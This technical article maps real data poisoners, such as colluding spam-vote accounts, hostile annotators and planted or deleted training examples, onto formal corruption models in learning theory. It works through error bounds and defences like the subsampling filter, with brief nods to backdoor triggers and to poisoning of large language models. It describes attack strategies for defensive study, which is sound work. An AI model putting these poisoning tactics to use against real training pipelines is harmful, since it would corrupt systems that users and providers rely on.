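# Which noise model fits which data poisoner: matching real attackers on training data to formal corruption models

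## The standard models of corrupted training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. A crowdworker who mislabels images, a marketer who plants web pages for a crawler to collect, or a vendor who doctors a dataset before selling it can change how the system behaves without having access to it. Tired annotators and faulty sensors do the same kind of damage by accident. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves what algorithms can and cannot learn from examples, has dealt with bad data since the 1980s. Theorists first fix a corruption model, a precise statement of what may change in the training data, who may change it, how much of it, and with what knowledge. They then prove how low an algorithm can keep its error under any corruption the model allows.

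A proof that an algorithm tolerates corrupted data covers only the kind of corruption its noise model describes. A guarantee against random labelling errors does not extend to a person who chooses which labels to falsify. An audit could find five per cent of the labels wrong in either case, but the cases differ in how those labels came to be wrong.

### Learning from clean data

Almost every corruption model modifies one idealised setting, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In the case of a spam filter, emails arrive from an unknown distribution D, and an unknown target function c gives each email x its correct label, spam or legitimate. A training sample consists of n independent draws from D, each paired with its correct label. A learning algorithm, or learner, uses the sample to produce a hypothesis h, a rule that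 labels any email. The true error of h is the probability that h mislabels a new email drawn from D.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the PAC learner's goal as returning, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose true error is at most ε. "Approximately correct" refers to ε, and "probably" refers to δ, which allows for the occasional sample so unrepresentative that no algorithm could learn from it. The learner must succeed for every distribution D in the distribution-independent version, but only for one particular D in the fixed-distribution version.

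No learner could meet this goal if the target c could be any function, because the labels of the emails in the sample would then carry no information about the rest. Theorists therefore assume that c belongs to a known concept class. A common example is the class of halfspaces, which are rules that add up weighted features, such as word counts, and compare the total with a threshold. The VC dimension d is the standard measure of a class's richness. It is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. If d is finite, a learner can meet the goal with a large enough clean sample by using empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which returns the rule in the class that disagrees with the fewest examples in the sample.

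Corruption models change only how the training sample is generated. The learner trains on corrupted examples but must still predict the correct labels of clean ones. The noise rate is conventionally written η.

### Labels that flip by chance

Random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird defined in 1988, is the mildest model. The emails are drawn at random as before and left unchanged, but each label is flipped with the same probability η, below one half, independently of the email and of the other flips.

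A learner cannot measure true error under this model, because it never sees the correct labels. It can measure the observed error, meaning the rate at which h disagrees with the noisy labels, and a line of arithmetic connects the two. Where h is right, it disagrees with the noisy label only if the coin flipped that label, which happens with probability η. Where h is wrong, it disagrees unless the coin flipped the label, which happens with probability 1 − η. Weighting each case by its frequency gives

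observed error = (1 − true error) × η + true error × (1 − η) = η + (1 − 2η) × true error.

The noise adds the same constant to every hypothesis's error and shrinks the differences between hypotheses by the same factor, 1 − 2η. With η = 0.2, a filter with 5 per cent true error has an observed error of 23 per cent, and a filter with 10 per cent has 26 per cent. The gap narrows from five points to three, but the better filter still has the lower error. Since 1 − 2η is positive for every η below 0.5, hypotheses rank the same on noisy data as on clean data, and ERM can still pick the best one without knowing η. At η = 0.5 the factor is zero and the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the ranking reverses.

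A learner can therefore make its true error arbitrarily small, but it needs more examples as the noise increases. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) gives d log(1/ε) / ((1 − 2η)²ε) as the number of examples, up to a constant factor, that suffices to bring the observed error within ε of its minimum. The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is about 1.6 at η = 0.1 and 25 at η = 0.4. Papers on this model often quote η as the best achievable error. They measure error against the noisy labels, with which even a perfect filter disagrees at rate η, so this minimum corresponds to a true error of zero.

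Class-conditional noise relaxes one condition. The coin may have a different bias for each true class, as when annotators overlook spam more often than they flag good mail. Write ρ₊ for the flip rate of spam and ρ₋ for that of legitimate mail, both below one half. Repeating the calculation class by class gives

observed error = constant + (1 − 2ρ₊) × missed spam + (1 − 2ρ₋) × blocked good mail,

with both kinds of mistake counted as shares of all mail. The two kinds now shrink by different factors, and the ranking can break. Suppose annotators mislabel 40 per cent of spam and no legitimate mail. A filter that misses spam amounting to 10 per cent of all mail adds two points to the constant, while a filter that blocks good mail amounting to 6 per cent of all mail adds six. The worse filter looks better. A perfect filter would still show the lowest observed error of all, so ERM finds the target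 eventually if the target is in the class. The distortion matters when the class contains no perfect rule and the learner has to choose among imperfect ones, as most real pipelines do.

A learner that knows both flip rates can correct the ranking by changing the loss it assigns to each prediction. Let y be the observed label, ρ(y) the flip rate of the class y and ρ(ȳ) that of the other class. A prediction that disagrees with y gets a loss of (1 − ρ(ȳ)) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), and one that agrees gets −ρ(y) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). Averaged over the random label flips, the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, as on clean data.

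Massart noise gives every input its own flip probability η(x), which an adversary may choose up to a bound η below one half. Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec gave the model its present form in 2006, although Robert Sloan and Ronald Rivest had worked with an essentially equivalent one since the 1980s. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) calls it more realistic than random classification noise because human annotators' error rates vary from item to item, and nobody knows in advance which items are hard. Random classification noise is the special case in which η(x) equals η everywhere, and class-conditional noise with both rates below one half is the case in which η(x) depends only on c(x).

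The same arithmetic still works, input by input:

observed error = OPT + average of (1 − 2η(x)) over the inputs that h gets wrong, each weighted by its probability.

OPT is the average flip rate, which is also the target's observed error. Every mistake a hypothesis makes adds at least 1 − 2η to its observed error, so a hypothesis whose observed error is within ε of OPT has true error of at most ε/(1 − 2η). Given enough data and time, true error can again go to zero. This requires the bound to hold at each input, not just on average. An annotator who always mislabels mail from one sender has a flip probability of one on that mail, and so falls outside the Massart model however rare that sender is.

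### Labels that an adversary picks

Under agnostic noise, an adversary changes any labels it likes, up to a share η of the data, and leaves the inputs alone. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) formalises this by having the adversary commit in advance to a function f, possibly a randomised one, that differs from the target c with probability at most η. The learner then receives fresh inputs x with the labels f(x). If the adversary instead sees the sample before choosing which labels to change, theorists call this nasty classification noise. The word "agnostic" comes from an older description of the same setting as agnostic noise, in which the labels follow some arbitrary function and the learner does not assume that this function belongs to the class.

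This is the first of these models in which true error has a floor that no amount of data removes. Suppose a newsletter makes up 10 per cent of all mail, and two possible targets agree on everything except whether the newsletter is spam. An adversary with a budget of η = 5 per cent flips the labels on half of the copies. The learner then sees the newsletter labelled spam half the time, whichever target is true. A deterministic hypothesis, which always gives the same input the same label, will therefore be wrong on 10 per cent of mail for one of the two targets. In general, the floor is 2η.

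Empirical risk minimization (ERM) achieves an error of at most 2η, up to sampling error. The target c differs from the corrupted labels f on at most a fraction η of the mail. ERM returns the rule that best fits those labels, so its rule also differs from f on at most η, and the two differences add up to at most 2η.

Some agnostic guarantees give error η where this argument gives 2η, because they measure error against a different function. Blanc notes that one convention measures a hypothesis against the uncorrupted target c and another against the corrupted function f, and that ERM achieves error of about η under the second. Only the first matters to someone defending a spam filter, since the filter should not reproduce the adversary's labels.

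### Whole examples that an adversary writes

Valiant proposed malicious noise in 1985, and Michael Kearns and Ming Li worked out its limits. The learner receives examples one at a time. Independently for each example, with probability η, the adversary may replace it with anything, such as a newly written email with any label. Otherwise the learner gets a clean example. Blanc, Huang and colleagues specify that the adversary knows all the earlier examples and none of the later ones when it chooses a replacement.

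The adversary now controls the inputs but no longer chooses which examples it corrupts. Because the coin flip does not depend on an example's content, the surviving examples are still a fair sample from D. The adversary therefore cannot selectively remove evidence and can only add examples that contradict it. In the newsletter example, if p is the newsletter's share of all mail, clean copies make up (1 − η)p of the sample. To split the newsletter's labels evenly, the adversary must add as many mislabelled copies as there are clean ones. It can add at most η, so this works only if (1 − η)p is no larger than η. The largest newsletter it can neutralise therefore has p = η/(1 − η), which is the error floor for deterministic learners. At η = 5 per cent the floor is 5.3 per cent, against 10 per cent under agnostic noise. ERM matches this floor, because a rule with at most ηn disagreements in total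 has at most ηn among the (1 − η)n clean examples.

The floor also limits how much noise a learner can tolerate at a given accuracy. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, no learner can achieve an error of ε on any nontrivial class once the malicious noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For an error of 1 per cent, the share of malicious examples must therefore be below about 0.99 per cent.

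Agnostic and malicious noise therefore cannot be ranked by strength. An agnostic adversary cannot write a new email, but at the same η it can force more error on a deterministic learner than a malicious adversary can, because it chooses which emails to corrupt.

Additive contamination is older than all of these and comes from statistics. In Peter Huber's model of 1964 the data come from the mixture

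D′ = (1 − η)D + ηE,

where the adversary chooses the outlier distribution E without sight of the sample. In the adaptive version, which Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, identify with what security researchers commonly call data poisoning, the adversary first inspects the clean sample and then adds its own examples. In neither version can it alter or delete a clean one. Budgets need some care here, since η is a share of the final dataset: to make up 10 per cent of the total, an adversary facing 1,000 clean examples has to add 111. Malicious noise is also additive in effect, because its clean examples remain a fair sample, and in what it lets the adversary know it falls between Huber's model and the adaptive version. The newsletter attack needs no sight of the data, since E can simply be the newsletter with the wrong label every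 time. The floor is therefore η/(1 − η) for all three.

Nasty noise, also called strong contamination, limits only how many examples the adversary can corrupt. In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999), the adversary sees the whole clean sample and knows the target, D and the learning algorithm. It then replaces examples of its choice with arbitrary ones. The number replaced must follow the binomial distribution that η-biased coin tosses would produce, which keeps the amount of corruption comparable with that of malicious noise. Many later papers instead allow the adversary to replace a fixed share η of the sample.

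Nasty noise extends malicious noise by letting the adversary delete examples. If a rare kind of phishing email makes up less than a fraction η of the mail, the adversary can remove every instance, and the surviving examples no longer represent D. The other adversarial models are restricted forms of nasty noise. In *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) obtain agnostic noise by forbidding the adversary from changing the inputs. They obtain the oblivious version, in which the adversary shifts the distribution before anyone draws a sample, by preventing the adversary from seeing the data.

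Bshouty and colleagues proved a lower bound of 2η on the error under nasty noise. The bound is no higher than the agnostic one because the attack used to prove it, flipping half the labels on one newsletter, changes no inputs. ERM achieves the bound here too. The rule it returns disagrees with at most ηn examples in the corrupted sample, which differs from the clean sample in at most ηn places, so the rule disagrees with at most 2ηn clean examples.

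All these floors apply to deterministic hypotheses. A randomised one can do better, as the newsletter argument shows. A filter that tosses a fair coin for each copy of the newsletter is wrong on half of them under either target, while a deterministic filter is wrong on all of them under one. In April 2026, Blanc settled the decades-old question of exactly how much randomness helps. The optimal error under malicious noise is half the deterministic floor, ½ × η/(1 − η). Under agnostic noise it is η. Under nasty noise it is 3η/2 for a learner that must work for every input distribution, and η for one that knows the distribution or has a trustworthy unlabelled sample. Deterministic filters can achieve the same improvement when no single input is common enough for the newsletter argument to apply.

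Among deterministic learners, ERM is optimal for malicious, agnostic and nasty noise, so a defender who misjudges the adversary would still choose the same algorithm. However, Blanc proved that no single randomised algorithm attains the best error for both malicious and agnostic noise. One of the new learners still achieves lower error under all three models than any deterministic learner can guarantee, so it is the natural choice for a defender who cannot tell which adversary to expect.

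### What an efficient algorithm can reach

The error floors so far are statistical limits, which depend on how much information about the target survives in the corrupted sample and assume the learner has unlimited time. Under that assumption, bad data does modest harm. As Blanc, Huang and colleagues point out, a brute-force search for the rule that agrees with the most examples achieves error of order η under malicious and nasty noise, for every class that is learnable from clean data. But the search can be far too large to run. A halfspace over a thousand word counts, with ten possible settings for each weight, gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. The noise models differ far more sharply in their computational limits, which concern what an algorithm can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the accuracy required.

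Under random classification noise, efficient algorithms can learn halfspaces to any accuracy. Much the same is true for many other classes, because statistical-query algorithms, a large family of learning algorithms, use the data only to estimate averages, and a learner can correct an average for random label flips.

*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Gouleakis, 2019) gave the first efficient halfspace learner under Massart noise, with observed error η + ε. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues later proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can get below the order of η, even when OPT is tiny, if the cryptographic problem Learning with Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. For example, if annotators mislabel one rare kind of email 30 per cent of the time and almost nothing else, OPT may be a tenth of a per cent, while the efficient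 algorithm's guarantee stays at about 30 per cent. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, 2020) showed that the same barrier holds for statistical-query algorithms without any cryptographic assumption.

Assuming that certain problems about random XOR formulas or lattices are hard, no efficient algorithm can learn halfspaces under agnostic noise noticeably better than random guessing, even when some halfspace fits nearly every label. The same is true under nasty noise, because a nasty adversary can do whatever an agnostic one can.

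None of these results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, which Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted in October. Other hardness results for learning may depend on the hypothesis, and any lower bound that does has lost its premise. The refutation does not make these problems easy in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm in OpenAI's parallel refutation amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

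Hardness for halfspaces under arbitrary distributions does not rule out positive results in other settings. Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that the standard decision-tree algorithms ID3, C4.5 and CART tolerate nasty noise up to a rate of order εγ, where ε is the target error and γ measures how far each split in the tree improves on guessing. They also proved a nearly matching upper limit. If ε and γ are both 0.1, the tolerable noise rate is of the order of 1 per cent. Most of Blanc's optimal learners are efficient only if they can call a subroutine that performs ERM, and ERM is itself hard for halfspaces with adversarial labels.

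The error column in the table gives the lowest true error that a deterministic learner can guarantee for every distribution, with unlimited data and time.

| Model | Who picks the affected examples | What may change | What the adversary sees of the sample | Best error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance, at one rate η < ½ | Label | No adversary | Any error above 0 |
| Class-conditional noise | Chance, at one rate per true class, each < ½ | Label | No adversary | Any error above 0 |
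| Massart noise | Chance, at a rate the adversary sets for each input, up to η < ½ | Label | Nothing | Any error above 0 |
| Agnostic noise | Adversary, up to a share η | Label | Nothing; all of it in the "nasty classification" version | 2η |
| Malicious noise | Chance, with probability η | Whole example | Earlier examples | η/(1 − η) |
| Additive contamination | Nobody; clean examples stay | New examples, a share η of the total | Nothing in Huber's model; all of it in the adaptive version | η/(1 − η) |
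| Nasty noise (strong contamination) | Adversary, a share η | Whole example | All of it | 2η |

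## Six questions that turn an attacker into a corruption model

A corruption model fits an attacker if it permits everything the attacker could do to the training data. It may permit more, as nasty noise does for someone who can only flip labels. Choosing a model means ruling out the ones that are too narrow and taking the mildest of those that remain. Six questions about the attacker are enough to do this:

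1. Which fields can the attacker change: the label, the input, both, or only new rows?
2. Who decides which examples the attacker touches?
3. What does the attacker see before acting: the sample, the pipeline, the finished model?
4. Which unit limits the attacker's budget: a share of the data, a number of examples, or a number of sources?
5. Do the bad contributors act independently, share a tool, or collude?
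6. Does the attacker want general damage or one chosen behaviour?

### What each answer rules out

**Fields.** *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines separate classes of attacker for flipping labels and for adding, removing and replacing examples. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all the literature deals with inserted or substituted text and that few researchers have studied deletion. Of the standard models, only nasty noise lets an adversary delete clean examples. Some attackers control the input but not the label. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures label it (NIST, the US standards institute, 2025). No label-noise model applies to this attacker,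 because the poison is in the inputs and every label may be correct.

**Selection.** Can the attacker choose which examples to corrupt? For an attacker who changes only labels, the answer separates Massart noise from agnostic noise. Suppose a platform sends each email to a hostile annotator with probability 10 per cent, whatever the email contains. The annotator may mislabel every newsletter they receive, but they receive only a tenth of newsletters. No kind of email therefore has a flip rate above 10 per cent, which makes this Massart noise with a bound of 0.1. If the annotator can instead pick emails from a queue, they can mislabel all the newsletters, and only agnostic noise permits a flip rate of 100 per cent there. For attackers who write whole examples, the same question separates malicious noise from nasty noise.

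**Sight.** An attacker who doesn't see the sample before corrupting it fits the oblivious version of a model, while one who inspects it first needs an adaptive version. This difference can matter even when every label is correct. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody) studies attackers who may substitute only correctly labelled examples. Such attackers cannot prevent PAC learning if they can replace only randomly selected examples and the class contains a perfect rule. When they can choose which examples to replace, up to a fixed share, the outcome depends on whether they choose before or after seeing the clean data.

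An attacker may also know only part of the pipeline, such as the algorithm but not the random choices it will make during training. Gao and colleagues prove one of their guarantees only against attackers who cannot see those choices. Access to the finished model matters when the owner retrains it regularly, because an attacker can test one version and adjust the data for the next. The standard corruption models describe a single training run, so it is safest to treat this attacker as adaptive.

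**Budget.** Five hundred bad examples make up 5 per cent of a sample of 10,000 but 0.05 per cent of a sample of a million. A defender can dilute a fixed number of bad examples by collecting more data, but not a fixed share. Gao and colleagues proved that learners can withstand attacks on a chosen input if the number of corrupted examples grows more slowly than the sample. They also proved that this is impossible for halfspaces if the number grows in proportion to the sample. A limit on sources, such as accounts or vendors, limits the share of bad examples only if each source's contribution is also limited.

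Published attacks are a poor guide to a real attacker's budget. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that poisoning research assumes attackers can alter an unrealistically large share of the training data.

**Coordination.** If three annotators each mislabel 20 per cent of emails independently, their majority vote is wrong on 10.4 per cent. If all three paste the emails into the same faulty classifier, they make the same mistakes and the vote is still wrong on 20 per cent. Their errors also cluster on the kinds of email that classifier gets wrong, which rules out random and class-conditional noise. Massart noise still fits only if users of the tool are a minority of the labellers on every kind of email. Colluders can each choose what to flip based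 on what the others have done, which violates the independence between flips that random, class-conditional and Massart noise all assume. The adversarial models already treat the corruption as the work of one attacker, so the defender only has to add the colluders' budgets together.

**Goal.** The attacker's goal changes which guarantee the defender needs, but not the corruption model. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* that the classic work on malicious and nasty noise considers only adversaries who want to raise the overall error rate. An email filter can meet a guarantee of 1 per cent overall error and still block every email from one bank. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) distinguishes attacks on a particular test input from attacks that push the decision towards a particular label. For a backdoor,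 the defender must also ask whether the attacker can put the trigger into inputs after training.

The table collects these results. A model is ruled out if it forbids something the attacker can do.

| Question | Answer | Models ruled out | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Existing labels only | Additive contamination | Selection decides between the rest |
| | Existing inputs, with or without labels | All label-noise models; additive contamination | Malicious or nasty noise |
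| | New rows only | All label-noise models | Additive contamination is the closest fit |
| | Clean rows can disappear | All except nasty noise | Nasty noise |
| Selection | Chance, below one half on every input | None | Massart noise for labels, malicious noise for whole examples |
| | The attacker | Random, class-conditional, Massart and malicious noise | Agnostic noise for labels, nasty noise for whole examples |
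| Sight | Nothing of the sample | None | Oblivious versions are enough |
| | Earlier examples only | Models whose adversary sees nothing | Malicious noise, or an adaptive version of another model |
| | The whole sample | The same, and malicious noise | Adaptive additive contamination, nasty classification noise or nasty noise |
| Budget | Share of the data | None | Use it as η |
| | Number of examples | None | Divide by the sample size |
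| | Number of sources | None | Cap each source and convert to a share, or use untrusted batches |
| Coordination | Independent | None | Other answers decide |
| | Shared tool | Random and class-conditional noise; Massart noise too if the tool's users are half or more of the labellers on any input | Treat the tool as one contributor |
| | Collusion | Random, class-conditional and Massart noise | One adversary with the pooled budget |
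| Goal | General damage | None | Ask for a bound on average error |
| | One chosen behaviour | None | Ask for a guarantee on the chosen inputs or trigger |

### Where motive comes in

The list omits motive because a learner receives only the labelled data. Suppose one annotator marks every email as legitimate out of boredom, and another does so because a spammer is paying. Given the same emails, they produce identical labels, so a learner trained on either set returns the same rule. If either annotator labels a random 10 per cent of the emails and everyone else labels correctly, the result is class-conditional noise, with a tenth of the spam mislabelled and none of the legitimate mail.

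The two annotators differ in what they might do next. The paid annotator can stop giving every email the same label, search for one sender's mail and mislabel only that, which would change the answers to the questions about selection and sight. The bored annotator has no reason to do this. Motive matters only as evidence about which answers will still hold next month.

The same annotator may also be careless for most of a shift and then deliberately mislabel one sender's mail, so it is better to classify what happens to the data than to sort annotators into honest and malicious. If careless errors affect 4 per cent of the labels and deliberate ones another 1 per cent, agnostic noise with η = 5 per cent covers the mixture, though it treats every careless error as adversarial.

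### A worked example: the "not spam" button

Consider an email provider whose filter moves suspected spam into a junk folder. When a user presses "not spam" on a message, the provider relabels it as legitimate and uses that label when it retrains the filter overnight. Spammers who control some of the accounts can press the button on their own spam.

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, called this a vote gaming attack. They studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where bots operated compromised accounts, and their detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counted at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter with this kind of attack between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

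The spammers' accounts change only labels, since a vote cannot alter a message. The spammers choose which messages to vote on. They are adaptive because they see those messages before voting and can learn how the current filter behaves by sending test mail, although they cannot read other users' mail. Their budget is the number of accounts times the votes the provider accepts from each. The accounts collude, since one operator directs many of them. The goal is a chosen behaviour, which is to get a particular campaign delivered.

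These answers point to agnostic noise, in the version where the adversary sees the sample before choosing labels. An example shows why the milder models fail. If a training set holds a million messages, 10,000 of them copies of one spam campaign, and the spammers' accounts relabel 9,000 of those copies, then 0.9 per cent of the labels are wrong, assuming all the others are correct. Random classification noise at that rate would flip the labels of about 90 copies and leave about 9,910 correctly marked as spam. Under the attack, nine in ten copies have the wrong label, so a filter that follows the majority will deliver the campaign.

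Massart noise fails too, because it requires flip rates below one half and the rate on the campaign is 90 per cent. Agnostic noise with η = 0.9 per cent permits the attack, and under it empirical risk minimisation has a guaranteed true error of at most 2η, or 1.8 per cent. A filter that delivers the campaign and is otherwise perfect meets this guarantee, because it errs on 1 per cent of mail. But that filter gives the spammers exactly what they wanted, so the provider also needs a guarantee for chosen messages.

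Massart noise would fit if every message reached more honest recipients who labelled it correctly than accounts run by the spammers. The spammers can prevent this by sending mail mainly to their own accounts, but then they also begin to control the inputs.

Spammers write all ordinary spam, but it still counts as clean input because it belongs to the distribution the filter has to classify. The inputs become corrupt when an operator sends mail to shape the training set, for example messages between fake accounts that no real user will ever receive. The operator then supplies both the text and the label, which rules out every label-noise model.

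If the fake accounts only add mail, and the provider draws its training examples at random from everything users report, each draw is a planted message with probability equal to the planted share. This is malicious noise as long as the spammers cannot see later draws or interfere with honest reports. Hijacked accounts can require the nasty noise model instead, because they belong to real people, and a spammer who controls one may be able to remove clean data by withholding or undoing the owner's own spam reports. Malicious noise also doesn't fit if the spammers see the whole sample before planting anything, but if they remove no clean data, adaptive additive contamination is a strong enough model.

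The choice matters because at a budget of 5 per cent, the error floor for deterministic filters is almost twice as high under nasty noise as under malicious noise. An attacker could conceivably reach that budget where accounts are cheap. *BotGraph*, a system for finding spammers' accounts, identified over 26 million bot-created accounts in two months of Hotmail logs, about 5 per cent of the over 500 million users covered. Bursztein suggests limiting the number of examples each user can contribute. This stops a few accounts from dominating the training data, but an attacker can get round it by registering more.

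Spammers can also poison a filter without voting. NIST describes a 2008 attack in which researchers filled spam with long runs of words common in legitimate email. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and blocked legitimate email. The labels were correct, the harm came from the inputs, and the goal was general damage. The answers on fields and goal therefore differ from those for the voting attack, even though both attacks target spam filters.

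### The same attacker in a security threat model

Security engineers would describe the vote-gaming spammers with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, can do and knows. In NIST's taxonomy, the spammers attack at the training stage and aim for an integrity violation, meaning wrong outputs that serve their purpose. They control part of the training data, including its labels, and have partial, or "gray-box", knowledge.

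That description covers fields and goal, and part of sight. It has no heading for who selects the examples, which unit limits the budget, or whether the contributors collude. A hostile annotator who receives a random tenth of the emails and mislabels one sender's mail could have the same entry as the spammers under every heading, even though the annotator fits Massart noise and the spammers do not.

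Threat models written for proofs come closer. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who has full knowledge of the data and training process and can modify up to n examples, moving each input by at most ε and each label by at most ν. Setting ε to zero gives label flipping, and setting ν to zero gives clean-label poisoning. A second version allows the attacker to replace n examples with arbitrary ones, which is nasty noise with the budget stated as a number of examples. Both versions treat a hundred examples from one account and one example from each of a hundred accounts as the same attack, so the effect of a per-account cap has to be calculated separately.

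Loose vocabulary can also make an answer unclear. Fendley and colleagues note that some papers use "stealthiness" for poison that is hard to detect, while others use it for a limit on how much data the attacker may poison. Only the second meaning describes a budget. "Poisoning" sometimes includes tampering with the training procedure, which falls outside every model of corrupted data.

Threat models record some things that corruption models leave out, such as control of the source code and the ability to query a deployed system. Grosse and colleagues would add cost, arguing that attackers act only when they expect the benefit to exceed it. The standard corruption models don't include cost, but the price of an account largely determines how many accounts a spammer can run, and so how large η can become.

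## Deciding how much the attacker sees and selects

A defender can usually find out whether an outsider can change labels, but it is much harder to find out whether the outsider has a copy of the training data or can influence which examples they get to corrupt. Sometimes a wrong answer to either of the last two questions doesn't change the guarantee.

### What sight of the sample adds

Blanc, Lange and colleagues give a deliberately contrived algorithm whose output an attacker can control only by seeing the sample. It takes a sample of fair coin tosses and outputs "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. Suppose there are 10,000 tosses and the attacker may change 1 per cent of them. An attacker who sees the tosses can count the heads, then guarantee a "yes" by turning over at most 50 coins or prevent one by turning over at most one. An oblivious attacker can only bias the coin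 in advance, for example to 51 per cent heads, and the output is still "yes" about one time in a hundred.

Most learning algorithms are less fragile. The same paper proves that unmodified statistical-query algorithms, which use data only to estimate averages, do about as well against an adaptive attacker as against an oblivious one. Seeing the sample hardly helps an attacker move an average, though it does help in hitting an exact count. As far as Blanc, Lange and colleagues knew in 2022, every algorithm with proven robustness to adversarial noise could be written as a statistical-query algorithm.

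### The subsampling filter

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) extends the result to every algorithm and every standard type of adversarial corruption, though the extension requires a larger sample.

A cost function ρ(x, y) can describe a type of corruption by assigning a cost to changing example x into example y. Leaving an example unchanged has cost 0, an infinite cost forbids a change, and the average cost over the sample may not exceed 1. Under nasty noise, every change has cost 1/η. At η = 5 per cent that is 20, so an attacker can change up to 50 of 1,000 examples. Under agnostic noise, changing a label has cost 1/η and changing an input has infinite cost. For deletion, turning an example into a blank has cost 1/η. For additive contamination, a share η of the sample starts out blank, and the attacker fills the blanks at cost 0.

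Each cost function defines a pair of attackers. The adaptive attacker sees the sample and makes any changes the cost function allows. The oblivious attacker replaces the distribution D with another, D′, such that draws from D can be turned into draws from D′ at an average cost of at most 1. Blanc and Valiant prove that a defender can convert any algorithm that withstands the oblivious attacker into one that withstands the adaptive attacker with the same cost function. The theorem does not connect different cost functions, so it does not provide a way to convert a defence against false labels into a defence against forged emails.

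The conversion, which they call the subsampling filter, has five steps:

1. Take an algorithm that needs n examples and withstands the oblivious attacker.
2. Collect m examples, where m is much larger than n.
3. Assume that the attacker sees all m and corrupts as many as the budget allows.
4. Draw n of the m at random, without replacement, and discard the rest.
5. Run the original algorithm on those n.

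Subsampling trains one model on one subset, unlike the defences that train many models on different subsets and take a vote. The subsample contains about the same share of bad examples as the full sample, but subsampling destroys any pattern that depends on the full sample's exact make-up. In the coin example, an attacker who sees a million tosses can set the total number of heads exactly. But the number of heads in a random 10,000 of them still varies by about 50 in either direction, so it is a multiple of 100 about one time in a hundred, just as under the oblivious attacker.

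The defender has to draw the subsample after the attacker's last chance to act. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (2019) describes an attacker who submits examples one at a time, watches which ones the sampler keeps, and uses this to make the kept sample unrepresentative. A pipeline that must sample as data arrives can use reservoir sampling, which keeps k examples and lets the t-th arrival replace a random one with probability k/t. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) proves that this method is robust to adaptive attackers if the reservoir is large enough.

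### Why a random subsample blunts the attack

Blanc and Valiant show that the theorem cannot be proved by matching every adaptive attack with a single oblivious attack that produces the same subsamples. This fails even for a fair coin. If an attacker can see the tosses and change up to half of them, they can change the minority tosses to match the majority. The sample is then all heads or all tails, with equal probability, so any two tosses from it agree. No single coin behaves this way, because a coin that lands heads half the time also gives mixed pairs half the time.

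A random choice between two oblivious attacks does reproduce it, with one fixing the coin at heads and the other at tails. Blanc and Valiant prove that, after subsampling, every adaptive attack is close to a random choice among oblivious attacks. Such a mixture succeeds no more often than the best attack in it, so the adaptive attacker gains almost nothing.

To find the mixture, they fix the values of k randomly chosen examples in the corrupted sample and consider the distribution of the rest given those values. In the coin example, one toss reveals all the others, so once it is fixed, the others are determined and therefore independent. In general, k of order n² ln d / ε² is enough to make the n examples in the subsample nearly independent. Here ε is the allowed difference in the attacker's chance of success, and d is the number of values the attacker can give any one example, counting its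 original value.

Fixing too many examples causes a different problem, because the result then describes one particular dataset, which no oblivious attacker could afford to produce. The error from this is of order n√(k ln d / m). Setting it equal to ε and substituting for k gives the sample size in the theorem:

m of order n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴.

For an algorithm that needs 1,000 examples, the first factor alone is 10¹². An ε of 0.1 multiplies this by 10,000. If the attacker can only flip a binary label, d is 2 and (ln d)² is about 0.5, so m is about 5 × 10¹⁵, leaving aside a constant that the theorem does not specify. Under nasty noise, with emails described by 1,000 yes-or-no features, d is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and m rises to about 5 × 10²¹. The theorem clarifies how the models relate, but collecting that much data to train on 1,000 examples is impractical. Blanc and Valiant advise practitioners who are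 unsure of their model to try subsampling, which is easy to test, but the general bound gives no guarantee at realistic sample sizes.

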